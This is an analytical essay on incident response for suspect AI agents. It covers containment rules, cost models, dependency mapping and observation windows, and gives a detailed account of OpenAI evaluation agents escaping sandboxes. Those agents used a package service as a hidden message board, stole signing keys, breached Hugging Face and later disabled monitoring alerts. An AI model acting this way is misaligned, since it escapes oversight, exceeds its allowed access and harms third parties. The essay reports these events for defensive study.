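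Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a database deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that deletion through the interface was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the website. PocketOS was luckier because, according to Abdelwahab, its backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway recovered all the data.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the interface would also take effect only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that Railway delayed the deletion of backups as well, and sums up the design as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But if an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

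Delayed deletion also lets responders use mild steps in more cases because it reduces the harm the worst action can do, though nothing comparable exists for reading data. If reversible refunds and deletions halved every harm figure in the support agent's example, the company would disable the credential only above p = 0.8.

### Mild steps chosen for comfort

Critics of the smallest-step rule suspect that people choose mild steps because those steps are comfortable. Cutting off access brings complaints within minutes, and everyone knows who ordered it. Harm that continues after a half-measure may not be discovered for months, if ever. A manager who wants to keep the service running therefore has a motive to believe that removing write access leaves 4,000 of the harm when the true figure is 7,000. At p = 0.3, that belief makes the expected loss from the mild step look 400 an hour lower than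 from disabling the credential, when it is really 500 higher.

A restored service can add to the false comfort. *STAIR* (2026), a paper on planning incident response with AI agents, points out that availability may return while stolen credentials and the attacker's ways back in remain. An attacker may also change strategy to get around the restriction, as *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) warns. The company's formula has no term for this. If removing write access prompts an intruder to copy every record that night, the 4,000 is far too low. OpenAI tried a narrow fix on its evaluation agents in the summer of 2026, and it failed.

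The hourly comparison also assumes that every option lasts equally long. At p = 0.3, removing write access for two days results in 76,800 of expected harm and lost service. Disabling the credential for three hours, while staff give each job its own credential, results in 6,000. Disabling a credential briefly can therefore be the smaller step overall if it lets the company resolve the incident.

These objections are good reasons to attach conditions to the rule. A mild step needs an expiry time and a written list of the routes it leaves open, so that it doesn't become permanent just because nothing more seems to happen. *STAIR* keeps a similar list in software and carries each known but unresolved route through every later stage of the response. The triggers for a harsher step should also be unambiguous events. For the support agent, the company might disable the credential at the first stray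 read after the restriction, at the first use from an unknown machine, or if the log of reads stops arriving. If the company could detect none of these, it could not tell that the mild step had failed, and it should cut access further at the start.

### Government guidance in 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected agent run, pausing similar agents and revoking the credentials the agent accessed. This response does not start with the mildest step, although Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the pause for similar agents depends on the severity of the incident.

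The practices do share the idea of setting triggers in advance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists them as unintended activity, the failure of a control, and monitors that go down or are tampered with. Under the last trigger, an operator who can no longer see what the agent is doing stops it without waiting for evidence of harm.

This severity is consistent with the cost model, because few outside services depend on an evaluation and stopping one disrupts little. If disabling the credential in the support agent's example cost 500 an hour instead of 2,000, removing write access would never be the best choice, and the company should disable it as soon as p passed 0.05.

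The practices are less useful for an agent that is already serving customers. They cover agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, but an action counts as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker. They therefore don't cover a support agent that obeys a hidden command in a ticket. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but not the tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in that argument, but the argument is right for the shared credential, because a thief's reads would show up only in the records system's own log.

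NIST has not yet written the guidance a company in this position would need. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop doubted whether isolating one machine would stop an agent with access to many tools. It also reports that NIST said containment by permission needs more attention. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its incident guide to AI and write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

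## How OpenAI contained its evaluation agents in June and July 2026

OpenAI had to contain its own AI agents twice in July 2026. The first time, it repaired one server and let the agents keep running. Within a week, they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The second time, OpenAI blocked the whole evaluation, removed the server and restricted access to the model.

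The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Many research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, much as the support agent and three other jobs do in the invented example.

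The most detailed account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They come from METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, so the evidence for containment decisions before and after those dates comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

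### The alert on 27 June

Agents had been misusing the package service since May. They used it as a message board, leaving files for other agents to read, and on 26 May they used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service and created two accounts of their own.

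The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. A test of hacking ability probably sets off security alerts fairly often, and this alert came from a known source inside the company's network. But the responders had also learned that the agents were no longer staying inside their sandboxes. Over the following week, agents ran their own code on the package server and shared credentials and techniques through the board. OpenAI reports that it did not find the unauthorised administrator access until 5 July.

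### The narrow fix of 5 July

The agents sent so much traffic to the package service that it went down late on 4 July. Engineers restoring it the next day saw unusual activity and opened a security incident, at 19:50 UTC according to OpenAI's table of events. They found that someone had gained administrator control and installed ways to keep it. Later that day they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

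A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident time listed in the table. Responders had blocked the route agents used to become administrators and removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Over the two days they also restricted the kinds of request agents could send. At 12:56 the service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, which is only limited evidence that it would block others. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

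At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. The fix had lasted 46 hours and 50 minutes. They had found a different, previously unknown weakness, so blocking the old route did not stop them. By 16:01 they also had a new message board on the same service. The board accepted messages from callers without a credential, so removing the shared credential did not affect it.

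The responders had treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired the server competently and quickly, but the behaviour came from the model. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the board had been trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Wiping the server removed the agents' messages but not whatever the model had learned about using such services.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI meant to remove the board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI executives, reports that the company discovered the messages and revoked the agents' ability to post. In its later post, OpenAI says the rebuild cleared the board as a "side effect" and that the leaders handling the incident did not know of the board or grasp its significance. OpenAI's account fits better with how narrow the fix was. It also means that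 information was lost within the company, because one team had seen the board in late May and responders had linked it to ExploitGym on 27 June.

OpenAI rebuilt the server and let the models continue training, which the blogger thezvi calls "utterly insane" in *What Happened*. The criticism is fair, but stopping the training alone would not have prevented the break-in, because the model had already learned to use the service in this way and the break-in happened during evaluations. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to stop running that model with access to the package service.

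### What the agents reached

After regaining internet access, the agents looked for solutions to their test questions and guessed that Hugging Face might hold some. On 10 July they found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed. At 04:38 the next morning they obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's production machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 such machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

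According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Stopping any one of them would have achieved little, because others could still use what it had posted.

The agents also got further into OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July they obtained year-long access tokens for the package service. On 13 July they stole the key the service used to sign its tokens, which let them make administrator tokens whenever they needed them. No alert led OpenAI to act on any of this for six more days.

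### The broad cut from 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity linked to the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine running the package service and created another administrator account. OpenAI says it is now building tools to stop evaluations "quickly and conclusively" by type of task or agent, which suggests that its responders lacked such tools in July.

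In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. They then cut off access at almost every level.

| Where the cut fell | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Resumption on 7 July | Active runs stopped; all new launches blocked |
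| Package service | Rebuild with the known route blocked | Access blocked, then complete removal from the research environment |
| Credentials | Agents' credentials revoked; shared one withdrawn from new workloads | 22 administrator accounts removed |
| Network | Limits on requests to the package service | All outbound access denied at first |
| Machines | Replacement of the package service | Rebuild of the whole compromised cluster |
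| Model | None reported | Training and inference stopped; weights locked away |

Some later containment steps made others less critical. Removing 22 administrator accounts would not have kept the agents out while they could still sign new tokens with the stolen key, but removing the package service from the research environment took away the system that accepted those tokens.

In one run on 19 July, agents from a different internal model found the stolen key material, and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read. The new agents used it to gain administrator access again. Stopping only the model behind the original break-in would therefore have left a working way in for the next model that used the service.

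OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads in the model's family were shut down and the weights were locked. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) that had received little traffic. Since these steps were still needed, the 23 July report was premature or covered less than it seemed to. A rarely used checkpoint is easy to miss, like the fraud check in the invented example.

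The response disrupted OpenAI's own research, but the company says that customers lost neither data nor service. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The blocked work included safety research, which OpenAI prioritized when it began moving workloads to more secure environments.

### How Hugging Face contained its side

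Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who was attacking. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion but that the company did not know which model powered the system. By then the company had closed the weaknesses used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution.

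It used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A response plan that relies on a hosted model could fail for the same reason.

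In its disclosure, Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" but didn't describe an outage, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI later reported that agents had downloaded a private 731 MB file from one user's account and copied rows from private datasets, including some into public datasets.

Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens. This is sensible after such a theft, but each user must then work out which of their jobs still need the old token.

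None of these steps could stop the agents, which ran on OpenAI's machines. They kept working against OpenAI's systems for at least six days after the last intrusions into Hugging Face.

### How the two companies found they had one incident

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and did not know that its agents were the intruders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised this.

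The agents had been storing files in an outside account whose owner had accidentally exposed its password or key in public. On 20 July OpenAI's responders preserved those files, found Hugging Face credentials in them, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

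The files were publicly accessible, so leaving them up put the stolen credentials at further risk. OpenAI copied the files before having them taken down, which preserved the evidence that first linked the two cases.

### Restoring the workloads

OpenAI resumed its research in stages. Immediately after the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then examined each workload separately. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to resume. OpenAI's technical report, eight days later, says ExploitGym remained disabled and that less risky cyber evaluations would not resume automatically.

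Despite the new controls, OpenAI found on 20 September (the date given in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*) that a research model had got around its restrictions. The model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

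Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the new environment. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they had used. These attacks were a much harder test than three rejected requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This careful wording does not rule out a route that takes effort to exploit or one that the monitors would catch.

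The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has not restored live internet access for frontier training, and models now practise on stored copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) repeats the rule and adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research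 to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI began blocking outbound access in July as an emergency measure, and a version of that block is now normal practice for training.

### What each rule would have advised

On 27 June, someone following the rule of cutting at once would have stopped the ExploitGym run. This would have done little harm, because no customer depended on the run and OpenAI could start it again. If, to use invented figures, stopping it cost $50,000 in lost work and leaving a real compromise alone cost $5 million, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real compromise was above 1%. Responders who had just seen agents using a shared server to reach other machines could hardly have put the chance below that.

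Applying the smallest-step rule gives nearly the same result. Stopping one evaluation disrupted less than removing the agents' write access to the package service would have, even though they only needed to download from it. Many workloads shared the credential, so changing its permissions would have affected all of them. Some agents also already had administrator rights that would have let them reverse the change. Stopping the evaluation would still have left the two administrator accounts and the message board for agents in other runs to find.

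Those leftovers are the best argument for watching first. Examining the server for a few hours on 27 June might have revealed the accounts, and responders could then have removed everything together. They could also have stopped the run and examined the server afterwards. Secrecy had little value here, because the agents looked for another route whenever the old one stopped working, whether or not they knew that anyone had found them. OpenAI's actions on 27 June should not count as watching first, since its report mentions no signals to watch and no date for a second decision.

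By the evening of 5 July, OpenAI was following the rule of cutting at once, at least for the server. Its mistake was the restart. All three rules are mainly about how to cut, and less about when a suspect workload may come back. Still, OpenAI could have applied the smallest-step rule in reverse by returning the package service to ordinary research first and keeping ExploitGym off it. A team that believed in watching first would have wanted to know every route before restarting, and might have learned of the May sightings by asking other teams. It might not have found the weakness that the agents used next, because nobody knew of it.

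If OpenAI had watched the restart closely, it would have had a good chance of stopping the agents in time. They reached the internet 76 hours before they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's machines. An alarm on any successful outside request from the package service, with someone ready to stop the evaluation, could have ended the incident on 8 July. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would also have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors while studying this incident, so that result may overstate how well they work.

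Another, narrower option was to remove the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, though this depends on knowledge that came later. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the people who built the test suspected some of its tasks were impossible. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have reduced the agents' reasons to look for outside help, but it would not have contained the agents, because they would have kept the same access.

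The rules lead to nearly the same decision for 19 July. Someone had gained unusual access to a core service, few people depended on the evaluation, and every hour of watching exposed more secrets. Once responders found the link to Hugging Face, no mild step could plausibly have reduced the expected harm to an acceptable level. Parts of the broad cut later proved unnecessary for some workloads, but it was justified because responders could not yet tell which workloads those were.

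The earlier decisions were harder than they look in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many alerts from cyber evaluations before 27 June had been false alarms. If there were hundreds, the on-call staff had some reason to discount one more. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ in how much blame OpenAI accepts. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

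The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse than the one on 27 June. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service and installed ways to keep control of it, and which evaluation the earlier scanning had come from. That was enough reason to keep the evaluation off for another week, even if they could not foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

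## Can dependencies be known before the cut?

A company whose support agent shares a credential with three other jobs has more to lose from a broad cut than OpenAI did in July. Before revoking the credential, the company wants a dependency map, which lists the credential's consumers and what each one needs. Teams build these maps by asking owners, searching code, reading logs, watching network traffic, tracing requests, or switching something off to see who reports a problem. Each method misses consumers that another would find.

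### Owners, code and logs

Asking owners is quick and can reveal a job that runs once a year, but the company has to know whom to ask. When Microsoft began moving to the cloud, its engineers had a poor inventory of servers and didn't always know who owned one, according to the company's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*. Owners also miss dependencies. *Approaches to Modeling the Impact of Cyber Attacks on a Mission* (2017) compared maps based on operators' answers with maps built automatically from network traffic. The traffic revealed a "surprisingly high number" of dependencies that the operators had not identified, including some created by misconfiguration. Inventories of AI agents have gaps too. Security Magazine reports a survey in which only 65% of organisations had all their AI identities in a formal system, and 6% did not track them at all.

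A search of code and configuration can find consumers that haven't run lately. For example, the month-end report's settings refer to the credential even when the report isn't running. But a search also turns up abandoned jobs, and it covers only the places someone thinks to look. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide to replacing a retired model, lists several places that a search of code repositories won't reach, such as secrets managers and the settings of third-party automation tools. Software can reconstruct a system's structure from its code, but *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) reports that only nine of the 13 such tools it identified could be made to run, so a team that has never used one can't count on getting it to work during an incident.

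Access logs record real use of the credential. A last-used record is much weaker evidence because it keeps only the latest use. The support agent calls the records system all day, so its calls would overwrite any trace of the fraud check. Even a full log helps only if its entries identify the caller by something besides the credential, such as a network address or software name.

Providers' records can have gaps. Google says standard keys for its Gemini models do not identify the caller. Its newer keys act under a named service account, but their requests don't appear in that account's usage metrics. A responder who relied on those metrics could conclude that a busy account was unused.

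### Network traffic and request tracing

Network monitoring shows which machines talk to each other, without changes to their software. It has trouble with network address translation, which rewrites the addresses on traffic passing through a gateway, so many machines can appear as one. In *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025) tested four discovery tools on three sample applications with 16 to 34 known links each. This table gives the share of real links each tool found, from its worst application to its best.

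| Tool | No translation | Translation on the team's own machines | Translation outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretta | 79–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coroot | 79–100% | 75–88% | 0–19% |
| DeepFlow | 52–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ripple | 71–100% | 71–100% | 71–100% |

None of the tools reported a false link when there was no translation. When translation happened outside the team's machines, only 24% of the links Coroot reported in one application were real, and 46% in another. Ripple did best overall, but it is Landau and colleagues' own tool and has to run on the machines at both ends of a connection.

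The best result for the largest application missed seven of its 34 links. Landau and colleagues explain that the tools detect only services that exchange traffic during the test, and their instructions for repeating the experiment allow one minute per run. Ripple missed three more links because it started from one service and followed its connections, so it never reached parts of the application that had no connection to that service.

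Some older methods infer dependencies from the timing of traffic and let the user miss fewer of them by accepting more false alarms. *CT-NOR* (2012) found 85% of true dependencies with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 95% with a rate of 10%, in a test on one day of hand-labelled traffic at a single web proxy. In a network with 1,000 pairs of services that might be linked, ten of which are, the stricter setting would find eight or nine of the real links and report about ten false ones. The looser setting would find perhaps one more real link but raise the number of false ones to about 99. Checking every link it reported would take nearly two hours at a minute each.

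All these tools map connections between machines or programs, but they don't show which credential each connection used. If the company's export server connects to the records system with two credentials, the team can't determine from a traffic map which one the nightly export needs.

Request tracing attaches an identifier to a request and follows it from service to service, so it can reveal indirect dependencies. Landau and colleagues point out that services without the tracing code, often old or third-party software, produce no trace data. They also cite measurements in which full tracing cut throughput by 38% to 44%. Tracing is useful in an incident mainly if the company installed it beforehand.

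### The scream test

Microsoft's engineers dealt with their poor inventory by turning off servers that seemed inactive and waiting for someone to complain. They called this the scream test. About 15% of machines turned out to be unused. Others were needed only a few days a month, so a short test would have wrongly marked them as unused.

A scream test works only if a consumer calls during the interruption and somebody notices the failure. Because the fraud check runs rarely, disabling the credential for an hour would catch it only about 0.4% of the time. A job that retries quietly, or produces an empty report instead of an error, might not cause a complaint. During an incident, a team may still have reason to try a scream test even if it reveals little about consumers, because the interruption stops some harm while it lasts.

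Ready-made containment tools don't necessarily identify dependencies before the cut. AWS warns that its automated procedure for blocking a compromised identity may break applications that rely on that identity, but none of the listed steps identifies those applications. A trial mode previews the changes to the identity but not what they would break.

### How much log is enough

Suppose a consumer calls at random, at an average rate of λ times a day. A log that covers W days contains no call from it with probability e^(−λW). In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the fraud check makes three calls in 30 days, so λ is 0.1. The probability that a seven-day log contains no call from it is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. To reduce that to 5%, the company needs about 30 days of logs, which makes λW about 3.

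The month-end report runs on a fixed date, so the formula doesn't apply to it. A seven-day log that starts on a random day of a 30-day month has a 7/30, or 23%, chance of including the report.

| Length of log | Misses the fraud check | Includes the month-end report | Shows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 50% | 23% | 12% |
| 14 days | 25% | 47% | 35% |
| 30 days | 5% | 100% | 95% |
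| 90 days | 0.01% | 100% | Over 99.9% |

A week of logs will almost certainly include the nightly export, which may make the dependency map look complete, but there is only a 12% chance that the logs will include both of the other jobs.

These odds depend on the assumption that calls are random. If the fraud check ran exactly every ten days, a seven-day log would catch it 70% of the time. If all three runs fell on the same afternoon each month, the log would catch them only 23% of the time, as with the month-end report. The chance of missing at least one consumer also rises with the number of consumers. With ten independent jobs as rare as the fraud check, a 30-day log would miss at least one about 40% of the time. A yearly tax job would appear in a 90-day log only about a quarter of the time.

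### Dependencies particular to AI

AI agents often act with access delegated by a person. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 31% of organisations said agents operate under a human user's identity. If the support agent worked under the account of the employee who set it up, disabling that account would stop both the agent and the employee, and the agent's reads would appear in the log as the employee's. A search for service accounts would not find the agent.

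Agents may also depend on other agents. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, cites an AGAT Software survey in which only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility of which agents communicate. It also says that 25.5% of deployed agents can create and instruct others. These figures are second-hand and rough at best, but an agent created by another for one task can appear and disappear between two updates of a dependency map.

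A shared document store hides dependencies because the programs that use it never contact each other. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that Ripple has a similar limit with message brokers, which pass data between programs. It shows each program's connection to the broker, but not which programs rely on each other's data. Suppose the support agent saves summaries of solved tickets in a shared folder and a sales agent reads them. If the company stops the support agent, the sales agent will carry on with increasingly old summaries, much as Salesloft's deal-summary agent did during the Salesforce outage.

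Applications can also depend on a particular model by name. TecAdmin reports that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2026 and said it would send requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Some requests may fail because the newer model rejects old settings, but most applications would keep running on a different model, with a different price and perhaps different quality. The same would happen if a team contained a faulty model by redirecting its name, and nobody would report an outage even if an application relied on something that only the old model did well.

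### The maps keys that opened Gemini

A key may open several services, and it can gain access to more after it is issued. In February 2026, the security company Truffle Security described a large example in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon). For years, Google had told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret and instructed them to paste the keys into the public code of a web page. If a colleague later enabled Gemini in the same Google Cloud project, existing unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini too, without any warning from Google.

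Leon's team searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 keys that gave access to Gemini. One had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed.

Truffle Security makes a scanner for leaked keys, so it benefits from the attention, but Google's response supports the main finding. Leon says Google first called the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug after seeing examples from its own sites. A Google spokesperson told The Hacker News that the company had worked with the researchers to address the issue (*Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access*, 2026). Google later announced that Gemini had stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google planned to reject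 all keys of the old type by September.

The amount of harm is less certain. Leon's test of Google's own key returned a list of available models, which proves the key worked but not that it exposed private files. He doesn't report how many of the 2,863 projects had any files to expose. The Hacker News also mentions a scan by the company Quokka that found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but that figure counts Google keys in general, whether or not they give access to Gemini. The best-known loss, a bill of $82,314 over two days, comes from a Reddit post.

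A company that discovers a stranger using its maps key to run Gemini could revoke the key, but its maps would stop working. Google's documentation describes a narrower option, restricting the key to a chosen list of services that leaves out Gemini. The company would need to know every Google service it uses the key for, because any service missing from the list would stop working too, but it wouldn't need to know every web page that uses the key. All Gemini requests with that key would fail, including those from a colleague's project, which would need a separate key.

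### What a responder can do in an hour

A responder who suspects the support agent can't wait 30 days to collect logs, but the company may already have them. An hour is enough for these steps:

1. Block the agent's own network address at the records system. This requires knowledge of only one caller, whereas a list of allowed addresses requires knowledge of all of them. It stops the agent's stray reads but not a thief on another machine, and it also blocks any job that shares the agent's address.
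2. Search every log that already exists, grouping the calls by address, software name and time of day. With 90 days of logs, the chance of missing the fraud check is about 1 in 8,000.
3. Search the code, job schedules and secrets manager for the credential's name. This can find the month-end report even if the logs go back only a week.
4. Announce when the credential may stop working and whom to call. Ask the finance team directly about jobs that run at the end of a month, quarter or year.

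If the company still has to disable the credential, it can reduce the risk from an incomplete map by keeping the cut short. A consumer causes an unexpected failure only if it is missing from the log and makes a call during the cut. For a cut of D days, the probability of both is e^(−λW) × (1 − e^(−λD)). With a seven-day log and a four-hour cut, the fraud check has a 50% chance of being missing from the log but only a 1.7% chance of running during the cut, so the chance of both is about 0.8%.

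A job that runs less often is more likely to be missing from the log but less likely to run during the cut. The product of these two probabilities is therefore largest at an intermediate rate, λ = ln(1 + D/W)/D, and this maximum is the worst case for any single consumer that calls at random.

| Log available | Length of cut | Worst-case chance of a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 hours | 0.9% |
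| 7 days | 7 days | 25% |
| 90 days | 7 days | 3% |

A responder can use these limits without knowing how often the missing consumer calls. The limits don't cover jobs on a fixed schedule, since a four-hour cut on the last night of the month will break a month-end report that runs in those hours. They also hold only if the responder can tell the callers in the log apart. If the fraud check and the agent reach the records system through the same gateway and use the same software, even 90 days of logs may show them as one caller.

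### Whether separate identities make the map unnecessary

Some security specialists would avoid most of this work by giving every agent its own identity, with its own credential and permissions. If the support agent had its own credential, revoking it could not break the export, the report or the fraud check. The log would also separate the agent's reads from those of the other three. The company would still need to know who relies on the agent, but it would no longer need to find out who else uses the agent's credential.

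Surveys disagree widely about how many organisations work without this separation.

- Baron reports that 43% use shared service accounts for agents and 36% give an agent a dedicated identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer.
- *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) puts sharing at 69% and separate, limited identities for each agent at 32%.
- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* says 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions.
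- The Nexus Guard gives 45.6% for keys shared between agents and 21.9% for agents treated as independent identities.

The surveys' questions differ, and their sponsors often sell a remedy. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey that Baron reports and helped write its questions. The estimates for separate identities range from 22% to 36%, a narrower spread than the estimates for sharing. By any of these estimates, most organisations could not rely on separate identities in an incident today.

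Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the widely quoted share in its title at 68%. In Baron's report, that figure covers everyone who did not say they could distinguish the two "very clearly", so it may include organisations that can do so fairly well.

Separate identities take time to set up. Among Baron's respondents, 17% said that authentication for a typical agent takes less than a day to implement and maintain, 23% said one to three days, and 27% said longer. The rest did not know. A team is therefore unlikely to move four consumers to four new credentials in the first hour of an incident.

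More identities also mean more credentials to track. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* describes a SANS Institute survey in which 76% of organisations reported growth in accounts and keys that belong to software. A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. An identity that starts out separate may not stay that way, because a colleague can copy the agent's key into a script, just as a maps key can become a Gemini key when someone changes a setting. Short-lived credentials that work only from the agent's own machine would make this copying much harder.

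Dependency maps are always incomplete, but a team can estimate how likely it is to miss a job of a given frequency, and it can keep the cut short. Separate identities help more than a better map when a team is deciding whether to revoke a credential, because unrelated jobs don't share that credential. They don't help the customers waiting for refunds or the sales agent reading old summaries, so the company still has to find out who uses the agent's work.

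## How long to watch before the next decision

Responders who keep a suspect AI workload running to learn about it can leave it unrestricted or restrict it first. In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the company estimates a 30% chance that something is steering its support agent towards harm. Based on the earlier estimates, each hour of watching has an expected cost of $3,000 if the agent is unrestricted and $1,600 if it has lost write access.

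Removing write access is also the cheapest of the company's options at that probability, so watching with the restriction in place adds no cost. Watching without it costs $1,400 an hour more, which is worthwhile only if it reveals something the restriction would hide. It sometimes does, because an agent that can't issue refunds will never issue a false one. The company can recover much of that information by logging the refunds the agent tries to issue and the system refuses.

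### The parts of an observation window

An observation window is a period with a fixed end in which responders watch named signals before the next decision. It also needs an owner and a default action in case the signals settle nothing. For the support agent, the company might write down:

- **Signals:** a refused refund, a read outside the ticket, use of the credential from an unknown machine, or a gap in the log of reads.
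- **End:** 4 p.m., three hours after staff removed write access.
- **Owner:** the on-call security engineer, who may disable the credential without asking anyone.
- **Default:** disable the credential at 4 p.m. and keep the cut short.

The default is stricter than the restriction because a restriction that lasts for days does more harm than a brief cutoff. Without a default, responders treat an inconclusive window as permission to carry on.

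The signals should come from somewhere the workload can't reach. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents interfered with alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*, neither incident was in the top severity class, so nothing stopped the models automatically. The company should therefore take its log from the records system, which the agent can't edit.

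### What one alert is worth

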